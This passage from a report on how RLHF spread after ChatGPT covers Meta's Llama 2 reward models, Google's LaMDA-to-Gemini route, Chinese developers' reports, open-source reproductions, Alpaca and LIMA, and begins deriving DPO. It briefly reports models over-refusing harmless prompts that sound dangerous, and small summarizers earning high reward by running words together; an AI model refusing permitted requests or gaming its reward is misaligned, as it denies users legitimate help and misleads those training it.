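The starting date also matters. GPT-3 came out before anyone had shown convincingly that RLHF worked on language, and the full recipe for a general assistant appeared only in January 2022, with the InstructGPT paper. Other companies then had ten months before ChatGPT's release to read the paper, hire judges, build the software and train a model. Some did not manage this or did not try, but that is weak evidence that they never would have.

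Christiano was confident that others would have taken up RLHF once it mattered commercially, unless some cruder method worked just as well. His example was Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done "this or something else equally good".

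Schulman later confirmed part of this, telling Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that after GPT-3 he changed what he and his team worked on. He had worked on reinforcement learning algorithms since graduate school, so applying them to a language model was a natural step. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

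Christiano's example makes it likely that OpenAI would have arrived at RLHF, or something close to it, without him, but it is little evidence about other companies. Schulman's team worked in the same building as the people who had developed the method. The people thanked in the launch post include Leike, Ryan Lowe and Long Ouyang, who had all worked on InstructGPT, and Jacob Menick, first author on DeepMind's GopherCite paper. Habryka said that he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams in organisations that had not been influenced by Christiano's work, and there was no clear case of one before ChatGPT. Afterwards it became almost impossible to tell whether other companies would have arrived at RLHF without that influence, since every later adopter had seen ChatGPT.

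### Copying a success without knowing its cause

A rival developer in early 2023 did not have to settle any of this before acting. It had to decide whether to include RLHF in its own chatbot, and a simple calculation shows why even a sceptic might have done so. Let p be the chance that RLHF makes the difference between a successful chatbot and a failure, V the value of a success, and C the cost of adding RLHF. On average, adding it pays if

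p × V > C

As an invented example, suppose RLHF costs $10 million. If managers think a successful chatbot would be worth $50 million, they need to see at least a 20% chance that RLHF will be decisive to justify the spending. If they think it would be worth $1 billion, a 1% chance is enough. ChatGPT greatly raised estimates of what a successful chatbot would be worth. A manager who agreed with Christiano about the cause of ChatGPT's success, and so still thought RLHF was unlikely to be decisive, could therefore have approved a project in January 2023 that they would have rejected in October 2022.

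Developers also had reason to copy OpenAI's whole method. OpenAI had published its components, which were a base model, example conversations, rankings and PPO, and the combination had worked at least once. Testing whether one could be left out would take months, and a company that wrongly omitted one would have a worse product while its competitors gained users. Those users were valuable for training as well as for revenue. Hu reported that ChatGPT's growing use had given OpenAI feedback to improve its responses, and that analysts expected the company to benefit from being first.

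ChatGPT's visibility also brought executives into the decision to use RLHF. Few of them read papers on reinforcement learning, but they could try ChatGPT and read that it had 100 million users. They could also supply the judges, software and scarce specialists that RLHF needs. At Google, Pichai reassigned staff within weeks, when a research team might have argued for years to get them. Researchers who already wanted to try RLHF could now cite a famous example, whether or not it proved their case.

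Bing's chatbot probably strengthened the same lesson. Within about ten weeks, the public had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained with RLHF, behave well, and Bing's chatbot, reportedly trained without it, behave badly. Neither case established that RLHF made the difference, but Branwen's explanation of Bing's behavior was plausible enough for a company worried about its reputation to act on.

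A developer that copies in this way may misread why ChatGPT succeeded and imitate incidental features, such as its long answers or its frequent statements that it is a language model, a phrase that OpenAI's raters had come to favour. It may also put too little effort into what mattered, which by Fedus's account included the conversations. A company that adopted RLHF only because it was part of the recipe would have little reason to keep the reinforcement learning once it found an easier way to get the same product.

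## Meta, Google and Chinese developers in 2023

By the end of 2023 Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up Baichuan had all reported training chat models with RLHF, though the detail they gave varied widely. Meta gave the fullest account in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes the methods at length and gives the number of comparisons in each batch. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes the standard steps but gives no figures for the amount of data. Much of the evidence on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, comes from press coverage, including articles by 9to5Google and TechCity. Baichuan listed its reinforcement learning settings in *Baichuan 2* (2023), and Alibaba presented its models in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Another Chinese company, Zhipu, published *ChatGLM-RLHF* in April 2024.

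| Date | Developer and model | Method stated | Source | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Google, Bard | Employees rewrote bad answers or marked them down | 9to5Google | Vague: doesn't establish RLHF |
| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2-Chat | Two reward models, rejection sampling, then PPO | Touvron and colleagues | Clear |
| September 2023 | Baichuan, Baichuan 2 chat models | Reward model, then PPO | *Baichuan 2* | Clear |
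| September 2023 | Alibaba, Qwen-Chat | RLHF | *Qwen Technical Report* | Clear for some versions only |
| September 2023 | Google, Bard on PaLM 2 | Reinforcement learning from users' thumbs up and down | TechCity | Vague about the reward model |
| December 2023 | Google, Gemini | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, RLHF | *Gemini* | Clear in outline |
| April 2024 | Zhipu, ChatGLM | PPO and DPO, each tested after supervised fine-tuning | *ChatGLM-RLHF* | Vague about which 2023 releases used them |

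Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 without a comparable technical report, so there is too little documentation to classify its method.

The clear cases of RLHF adoption in 2023 all followed the InstructGPT paper by about a year and a half or more, but came within roughly a year of ChatGPT's launch. This timing suggests ChatGPT prompted them. It is weaker evidence of why these companies chose RLHF in particular, and only Meta's researchers explained their choice at any length.

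### Why Meta's researchers changed their minds

Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, trying to catch up with the closed "product" models ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. It released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues wrote that openly available base models already matched closed ones such as GPT-3, but that none could replace the closed products. They attributed the difference to heavy fine-tuning towards human preferences, which they said made those products safer and more useful.

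Many of the researchers had wanted to rely on supervised annotation, because a written example gives a model more information than a choice between two answers. They said that reinforcement learning was known to be unstable and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to people who worked on language.

Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2 with supervised training on public collections of instructions. The results improved notably when its researchers set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number that Meta had commissioned. Meta's LIMA project had found much the same. The researchers stopped collecting examples at 27,540. By then they had compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised that the model's were often just as good. Paying people to write more examples would have brought little improvement, so Meta had its annotators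 focus on comparing model answers instead.

Touvron and colleagues also gave more general reasons for the change. Like OpenAI's summarization team, they noted that a model trained by imitation learns from the annotators' worst answers as well as their best. The skill of the best writers also limits what it can learn. People are probably more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, and they can recognise an answer better than any they could write. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness".

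This is unusually direct evidence that a developer adopted the method for practical reasons. It is weaker evidence that the researchers were right, because they did not report what Meta would have achieved by spending the same money on more written examples. OpenAI's summarization team had left the same question open in 2020. Meta's researchers also counted a simpler method as part of RLHF, and much of what impressed them happened before they used PPO.

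### A million comparisons and two reward models

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or so close to the other that the choice was uncertain. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. As the models improved, annotators found it hard to choose between the answers in a growing share of the pairs.

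Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public sources, including the datasets that Anthropic and OpenAI had released. It trained its first reward models on these while it was still collecting its own data, and kept them in the mixture because they did no apparent harm. Meta therefore got training data as well as a method from the earlier adopters. It did not share its own data in return, and Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, noted at the time that there was no sign of a release of Meta's comparisons or reward models.

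Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, citing Anthropic's finding that the two can conflict. The table shows how often each model predicted the annotators' choices on tests of the quality it was trained to judge.

| Annotator's judgment of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
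| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The averages were not far above the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many of the pairs were nearly equal in quality. The models were much more accurate when one response was clearly better, and Touvron and colleagues thought those cases mattered most for improving the chat model.

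They also made use of the strength of each preference, which the standard recipe ignores. If d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, they trained the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(d − m)))]

where m is a margin that depends on the annotator's judgment. In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. Suppose the chosen answer already scores 1 higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, the same as if the two scores were equal, so training keeps pushing them further apart. This raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%, and overall accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%.

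During PPO, the reward was based on the safety model's score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if that score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it was based on the helpfulness score. A dangerous answer that the safety model detected therefore could not receive a high reward for being useful.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, each on a larger set of comparisons. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring ones. Meta used rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers it produced. For the fifth version, Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling.

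By this report's definitions, the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat had preference training and only the fifth had RLHF in the strict sense. OpenAI had taken a similar route in 2022, selling models fine-tuned on the answers that people had rated highest before releasing one trained with PPO. Meta instead used a reward model to select answers, so it could choose among far more of them than people had time to rate.

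The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the second version, and it had apparently lost some of the abilities of earlier versions. Adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data solved the problem.

Most of the calendar time went on gathering comparisons, and PPO itself took relatively little. Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours in total. They first had to fix a fault in their set-up that made the model about 20 times slower at writing answers.

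From the third version onwards, Llama 2-Chat scored above ChatGPT more than half the time on Meta's reward models for both helpfulness and safety. Llama 2-Chat had been trained to score highly on those reward models, which could have biased the comparison, so the team also used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 rated the latest version above ChatGPT in just over 60% of cases. The lead was smaller among human raters, who compared the largest Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time, called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, and preferred ChatGPT in the remaining 32.5%. The prompts did not include programming or reasoning. So in ordinary conversation, Meta had roughly matched ChatGPT less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

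Adding safety data seemed to have few drawbacks. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples constant and gradually increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. The safety scores rose while the average helpfulness score stayed the same, though both scores came from Meta's own reward models. With more safety data, the model also refused more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

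### What human ratings cost and who supplied them

Interconnects estimated that Llama 2's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 per comparison. In the 2017 experiments, 5,000 comparisons took $36 worth of labour at the minimum wage, or less than a cent each. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because a market rate includes the supplier's costs and profit. The work was also different, since the 2017 judges watched clips a second or two long, while Meta's annotators wrote prompts and read conversations averaging about 800 tokens.

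If the estimate is roughly right, the comparisons probably cost Meta more than the computing for pretraining. Llama 2's base models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, which at an assumed price of $2 an hour is $6.6 million, about a quarter of the estimated cost of the data. OpenAI had said that the entire alignment project for InstructGPT cost a fraction of what it spent training GPT-3, so a company that based its budget on the InstructGPT paper would have expected to spend much less than Meta did.

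Smaller contracts were available. In his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data delivered over perhaps six weeks. The buyer and the supplier use the early batches to agree on what good work looks like, and much of that data is later thrown away. The model should be visibly improving by the fourth or fifth week. A team doing this for the first time may not be able to use the data fast enough, and may have to keep paying people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Comparisons also become less useful as the model improves.

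Developers that could afford the data could not always get it either. Lambert writes that the data companies could not organise enough workers to meet demand, and favoured customers with large budgets or famous names. New buyers could struggle to get data quickly, and some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF avoid these problems by using judgments from AI models or reward models that others have built.

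Meta did not name its suppliers, but Touvron and colleagues found that data from different ones led to markedly different models. They put would-be annotators through four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing
- 42 questions about sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, on which candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time
- 31 questions about the quality of answers, on more than 26 of which they had to match the researchers' preferences
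- at least six written answers, which Meta marked by hand

Meta's approach was closer to the careful supervision in OpenAI's summarization project than to Anthropic's looser approach. It also meant that the "human preferences" Meta collected came largely from people who already agreed with the company.

Google drew on several groups for its ratings. Before Bard opened to the public, Google asked employees to try the chatbot and rewrite its bad answers. According to 9to5Google, they were to give a thumbs down instead of rewriting an answer if it was hateful or abusive, or if it dealt with legal, medical or financial advice. The ten most active contributors in one division would get to share their views directly with its head, Prabhakar Raghavan. Contractors did much of the later work, and in July Fortune (2023) reported complaints that they were overworked and underpaid. Google replied that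 using raters was only one of several ways it improved its AI.

### Google's route from LaMDA to Gemini

Google started collecting human judgments of chatbot replies before InstructGPT. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, tuned with the help of thousands of conversations between the model and paid workers. Five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, whether it was specific and whether it was interesting, and a quality counted as present if at least three of them agreed. Google collected safety judgments on a further 8,000 conversations.

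The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own replies. When a user wrote something, LaMDA produced several candidate replies, discarded any whose predicted safety was too low, and ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted chance that people would give the reply that label. A reply with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4. One with chances of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 3.8 and wins, even though it is less likely to make sense.

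LaMDA therefore already had something that worked much like a reward model, though it was trained on separate ratings instead of comparisons. Google used it to choose among replies and to select training data. Google scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining text and fine-tuned LaMDA on the best 800,000. It did not use reinforcement learning against the scores, which would have taught the model to write better replies in the first place.

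The results gave Google little reason to think it needed that step. People judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible, and Thoppilan and colleagues thought an untuned model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. LaMDA's replies came close to those of paid workers on some measures of quality, although the researchers warned that the workers had little training and no incentive to write well. LaMDA remained well behind people in safety and in backing its claims with sources.

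LaMDA's method therefore probably seemed good enough for a research project, but it was less suited to a product, because ranking several candidate responses to every message takes a lot of computation when millions of people use a chatbot.

Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The answers that employees rewrote were suitable for supervised fine-tuning, and Google could have used the employees' thumbs-down ratings to train either a LaMDA-style filter or a reward model. This evidence is compatible with RLHF but doesn't establish that Google used it.

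In May 2023 Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, a newer language model, and began offering RLHF to its cloud customers. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the launch on 10 May, and by late August the service was in public preview, according to Google Cloud. Customers could use it to adapt one of Google's models to their own preferences. In a test with the Japanese company Recruit Group, Google Cloud gave these scores for a PaLM 2 text model:

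| Tuning | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4,000 prompts | 76% |
| RLHF | 1,500 prompts and 4,000 human preferences | 87% |

The example comes from the seller and covers a single customer, so the size of the gain may not be typical. It shows that Google had working RLHF software that year and saw a market for it, but not how Google trained PaLM 2 itself.

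Google was more explicit about Bard in September. It announced, TechCity reported, that it had applied reinforcement learning using feedback such as users' thumbs up and down. But a thumb up or down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, and Google didn't say in the announcement whether it had trained a reward model on the ratings.

There is little doubt that Google used the method for Gemini, which it announced in December 2023. *Gemini*, the accompanying paper, which Google has since revised, describes the standard three steps. People compared answers and also judged single ones. Google repeated the last two steps so that the reward model improved as the language model's training exposed flaws in it. Google collected comparisons for much the same reason as Meta: for many tasks, people find it easier to say which answer is better than to write an ideal one.

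*Gemini* also compares a model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. When people judged the two models' answers to questions about images, the model with both kinds of training scored 0.223 ± 0.06 higher, on a scale from −1.5 (judges always strongly prefer the other model) to 1.5. The gain is real but moderate, and it applies only to images. Gemini also beat the September version of Bard at programming by 0.19, but it had a new base model as well as a new training recipe, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

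Google did not apply RLHF uniformly. It relied on supervised fine-tuning to improve how Gemini handled images for software developers, as opposed to users of its chatbot. Google continued to use RLHF in later training, however. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists a reward model and reinforcement learning among the stages of training, with verifiable rewards as an addition.

Google could have learned the method from several places. *Gemini* cites the InstructGPT paper for supervised fine-tuning and Anthropic's 2022 paper for RLHF. Google had also merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined organisation developed Gemini, so the model's developers worked in the same unit as people who had built RLHF systems. Google had access to both the papers and these colleagues before ChatGPT was released, but by 2023 it wanted a competitive chatbot much more.

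### What the Chinese developers disclosed

In China, as in the United States, some observers credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success. *AIGC In China* (2023), a survey of generative AI published in August, attributed that success to RLHF combined with GPT-3 and to efforts to reduce harmful answers. It then explained RLHF's three steps, citing the InstructGPT paper. The survey shows that the simple account of RLHF's role, which Christiano disputed, had become a standard explanation, though it can't show what Chinese companies were thinking.

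Turning the three steps into a working system was harder. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and Gao, 2023), a July report from Fudan University in Shanghai, called stable RLHF training "a puzzle". It attributed this to the difficulty of designing rewards and training the model, and to the enormous cost of trial and error at this scale. Researchers still lacked a reliable way to carry out the third step more than a year after the InstructGPT paper had described it.

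Zheng and colleagues examined the details of PPO and found that the most important were those that limit how much the model can change during training. They then built a more stable version called PPO-max. They published their code and reward models so that other groups could start from a working example.

Baichuan, founded in April 2023, released chat models trained with RLHF that September. *Baichuan 2* describes the usual PPO set-up with four networks. The company first trained only the critic, the network that estimates how well an answer is likely to score, for 20 steps. It then ran PPO for 350 iterations on its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

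Baichuan also weakened the drift penalty during training, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.005. For an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, this reduces the penalty from about 0.6 to 0.015. The model therefore had to stay close to its starting point at first, while the critic was still unreliable, and could move more freely later. Meta had used a fixed β of 0.005 for its largest models. Without published details like these, a newcomer would have to find them by trial and error.

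Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* described its chat models, "particularly those trained using" RLHF, as highly competitive, which implies that Alibaba had also built chat models without RLHF. Alibaba also reported that its specialised programming and mathematics models performed much better than other open models and slightly worse than closed ones, but this is little evidence of the effect of RLHF.

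Zhipu's evidence came later, in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. Its researchers applied PPO and DPO to models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and ran PPO for about 600 to 800 iterations. They found training stable without some of the usual adjustments to the reward, because they measured each reward against that of a reference answer. GPT-4 graded the results on AlignBench, a set of tests in Chinese, on a ten-point scale. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with PPO scored 6.75 overall, slightly above the 6.69 of a model more than twice its size from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 4.90, almost the same as the 4.91 of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The developers used different base models and data, so these scores can't show how much RLHF contributed.

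*ChatGLM* (2024) reports more than 10 million downloads of Zhipu's open models in 2023, including its models for code and images. It also reports that Zhipu adopted more effective alignment methods with each generation, but it does not link RLHF to a particular release from that year.

### Could the papers have been enough?

The Chinese developers had fewer known staff ties to OpenAI than Anthropic or DeepMind did, so they look like the best test of whether published papers could spread RLHF on their own. But the lack of documented ties is weak evidence that there were none, because technical reports don't list their authors' previous employers, and a researcher could have learned the method at any of several American companies.

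Even if no one had moved between the companies, Baichuan and Alibaba had much more than OpenAI's papers to work from by September 2023. They could read Meta's detailed account of Llama 2, download Fudan's code and reward models, use Anthropic's public comparisons, and test their own models against ChatGPT. Baichuan released an RLHF model about five months after its founding, which suggests that by then the gaps in the public instructions were small enough for a well-funded newcomer to fill.

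Touvron and colleagues at Meta took their reward model's basic formula from the InstructGPT paper, their PPO method from OpenAI's summarization paper and their weekly rounds of fresh data from a practice Anthropic had described. The team also cited 2020 research by one of its own leaders, Thomas Scialom, on training text generators with learned scores as a forerunner of its rejection sampling.

The ten months before ChatGPT were the clearest test of whether the papers alone would lead developers to adopt RLHF. Meta, Google and Alibaba were all building language models during that time, and none of them is known to have released one trained with RLHF.

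## Open-source developers and the role of published recipes

Large companies could pay people to fill the gaps in a published recipe. University groups, small companies and volunteers had the same papers but little money for human judges or failed training runs, so their record is a better test of how far publication alone could spread RLHF. A few of them reproduced it. But in 2023 most taught their models to imitate existing chatbots, and when many took up preference training late that year, they mainly used DPO.

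### What was public by early 2023

A small team could download much of what it needed, but not the parts that had made InstructGPT and ChatGPT distinctive.

| Ingredient | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Method | OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers | Many settings and coding choices |
| Code | OpenAI's code for its 2019 and 2020 projects | The code behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
| Comparisons | OpenAI's on summaries, Anthropic's on conversations | InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's |
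| Prompts | Those in the public datasets | Requests from OpenAI's customers |
| Guidance for judges | Descriptions and excerpts in the papers | The coaching that judges received in person |
| Models | Base models such as Meta's OPT, and a small summarizer from OpenAI | InstructGPT and ChatGPT themselves |

Some of the public material was hard to use. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains free software for them, tried to run OpenAI's 2019 code and described the problems in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Part of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar texts. The code ran only on a machine with eight graphics processors of a particular type, which only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour.

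The summary comparisons from 2020, which OpenAI had collected in numbered batches, were in better condition but came with little documentation. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tested a small reward model on them. The model predicted the judges' choices 77% of the time in one batch but 51% in another, hardly better than guessing, and outsiders had little means of finding out why.

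### Details that the papers left out

Hugging Face's team rewrote the 2019 code in PyTorch, the software library that most researchers had come to use, and matched OpenAI's results on the two style tasks. To do so, it had to solve a problem that readers could not have anticipated from the paper. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the library OpenAI had used, both include a routine called Adam, which decides how far to adjust each parameter. The two versions put a small stabilising constant in different places in the formula, so PyTorch's version makes much larger adjustments early in training with the same settings.

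After two passes of training, OpenAI's version had made no token more than about 1.2 times as likely as before, while PyTorch's had made one token 1.8 times as likely. By the team's measure, the model also drifted about six times as far with PyTorch's version. The problem was worse in a larger model. A developer who copied every published setting could still have ended up with an unstable training run.

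The team didn't attempt a full reproduction of the 2019 summarization work, because training was slow and brittle. One run took almost four days, which would cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. The model overfitted and didn't reproduce the copying behaviour that OpenAI reported.

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, but their paper appeared in March 2024, three and a half years after the original. They chose summarization because InstructGPT's broader tasks are harder to evaluate and take longer to train on. They list 25 details that matter for a faithful reproduction, some found in OpenAI's code and others guessed. The 2020 paper omitted the square root sign from one formula, and only the code showed the correct version.

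One of the details is how a model learns to stop. Developers put a special marker at the end of each example and add filler to short examples to make them all the same length. Many programmers use the same marker for both purposes. Because training ignores filler, the model then never learns to write the marker and often doesn't stop when it should. This would also interfere with RLHF, because the reward model gives its score at that marker. Huang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without the marker.

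With these details in place, the method worked. Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the best large model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, some of the smallest models earned high rewards by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time.

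Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University found failures of this kind hard to notice. In a run with ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, as they should, but people and GPT-4 judged that the answers were not improving. Three changes were more useful warnings: the answers grew longer, the model assigned unusually high probability to its next word, and it drifted further from the starting model. Published advice on drift also conflicted. Anthropic used a very weak penalty on drift, with β at 0.001, and saw little effect from it, while Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical for stability and set β at 0.05.

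### Free software for RLHF

Programmers were meanwhile turning the recipe into software that others could run. Hugging Face's TRL library dates from early 2020. It inspired trlX, which the open-source group CarperAI built for larger models. CarperAI's guide to the software, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, includes a one-line example that trains GPT-2 to use the word "cats" as often as possible. The user supplies a function that scores text, and the software trains the model to score higher. In early 2023, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* used trlX to take readers through OpenAI's summarization project.

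Two later packages came with detailed measurements. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's software, which runs all three InstructGPT steps from a single script. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described a package by developers from several Chinese technology companies and an independent team. The A100 and A800 in the table are Nvidia data-centre processors.

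| Software | What it automated | Hardware and time reported |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Supervised fine-tuning, reward models, PPO and later DPO | Can run on a single processor |
| trlX | PPO and a simpler offline method, spread over many processors | Models of 70 billion parameters and more; no times given |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All three steps | 13 billion parameters: 13.6 hours on 8 A100s. 66 billion: 9 hours on 64 A100s |
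| OpenRLHF | Placing the four PPO networks on separate processors, and faster writing of answers | 7 billion parameters: 8 minutes per 1,024 prompts on 16 A800s. 70 billion: 75 minutes on 32 A800s |

Microsoft advertised very low prices, such as $290 for a 13-billion-parameter model. According to a footnote, these figures cover only the third step, with one pass through about 132,000 prompts. Yao and colleagues also kept costs down by using a reward model with 350 million parameters, whereas Anthropic's had been as large as its assistant. They illustrated the result with a sample conversation, which is weak evidence that a $290 run produces a good chatbot.

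Hu and colleagues found that their software trained 70-billion-parameter models 2.3 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned and partly debugged. At the speeds they reported, training on 80,000 prompts would take about 10 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and four days for the 70-billion one. Most of the time is spent generating answers, which took up 80% of PPO training when they profiled a small model.

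The packages also spread the missing details, so users could benefit from these discoveries without knowing about them. OpenRLHF includes 11 adjustments that make PPO more stable, either on by default or available as options. *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL's version of PPO, cites both replication studies.

By the end of 2023, a small team could carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used public comparisons to train models on two well-known tasks, and their models beat the baselines about as often as the original models had. CarperAI and Stability AI had already released StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO on public preference data, in April 2023.

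Software could not supply good comparisons, though. Lambert puts the budget for such data at $100,000 to $1 million, which open groups could not afford. The lower figure is more than 300 times the price Microsoft gave for PPO on a 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's public data helped, and both Zheng's and Hu's teams used it, but Anthropic's own models had written the answers being compared. A team with a different model and different users could try the method with this data, but would have struggled to collect fresh comparisons round after round, as Anthropic and Meta had done.

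### Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of strong base models, to researchers. Within weeks other groups were using supervised fine-tuning alone to turn these models into chatbots, three of which became well known.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stanford University | Researchers from several universities | Meta and university researchers |
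| Released | March 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 65 billion |
| Training examples | 52,000 | About 70,000 conversations | 1,000 |
| Source of answers | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT, in conversations that users had shared | Mostly online forums; some by the researchers |

Alpaca's data cost less than $500 and its training less than $100. In a blind comparison by its student developers, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89. Vicuna's team had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and advertised that their model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In LIMA's evaluation, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of prompts and text-davinci-003's for 65%.

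Alpaca and Vicuna are imperfect examples of doing without RLHF. They were trained on answers from text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so they picked up some of its effects. LIMA is a better example because people wrote its training data.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023) soon challenged the imitation results. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained a series of models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other abilities, except on tasks that resembled their training examples. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, which impressed judges who didn't check the content. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models.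 This undermines imitation as a shortcut, but it doesn't imply that RLHF would have supplied the missing abilities.

LIMA drew a broader conclusion and proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining. Later training then mainly teaches the model which format to use, so a small set of examples can be enough. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat tests. But he argues that such gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks, and says this is why Meta wouldn't have trained its own chat models on LIMA's data alone.

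Meanwhile, the cheap models gave people a reason to skip RLHF. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase, and that many companies doubted they needed more than instruction tuning, another name for supervised fine-tuning. The doubt lasted longest among open developers, who couldn't afford the data for RLHF anyway.

The Fudan experiments suggest what such developers were missing. Zheng and colleagues had people compare a 7-billion-parameter English model before and after RLHF. On harmful prompts, people preferred the RLHF version in 62% of cases and the supervised version in 5%. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. A team that cared mostly about ordinary requests would have gained something from RLHF, but perhaps too little to justify months of work.

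### How DPO works

In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler method with the same goal as RLHF.

They began with the penalised reward that the third step of RLHF tries to maximise:

total reward = r − β · ln(p / p₀)

As before, r is the score of an answer, p is its probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. For any set of scores, there is an exact formula for the model with the highest average total:

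p = p₀ · e^(r/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, each with a starting probability of 50%. A scores 1, B scores 0 and β is 0.5. Then e^(r/β) is 7.4 for A and 1 for B, so the best model gives A 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%, and B the remaining 12%.

With real text nobody can calculate Z, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for r gives

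r = β · ln(p / p₀) + β · ln Z

A model's probabilities therefore imply a score for each answer. The more an answer's probability has risen since the start of training, the higher its score.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices, uses only the gap between two scores. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

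d = β · ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β · ln(p(B) / p₀(B))

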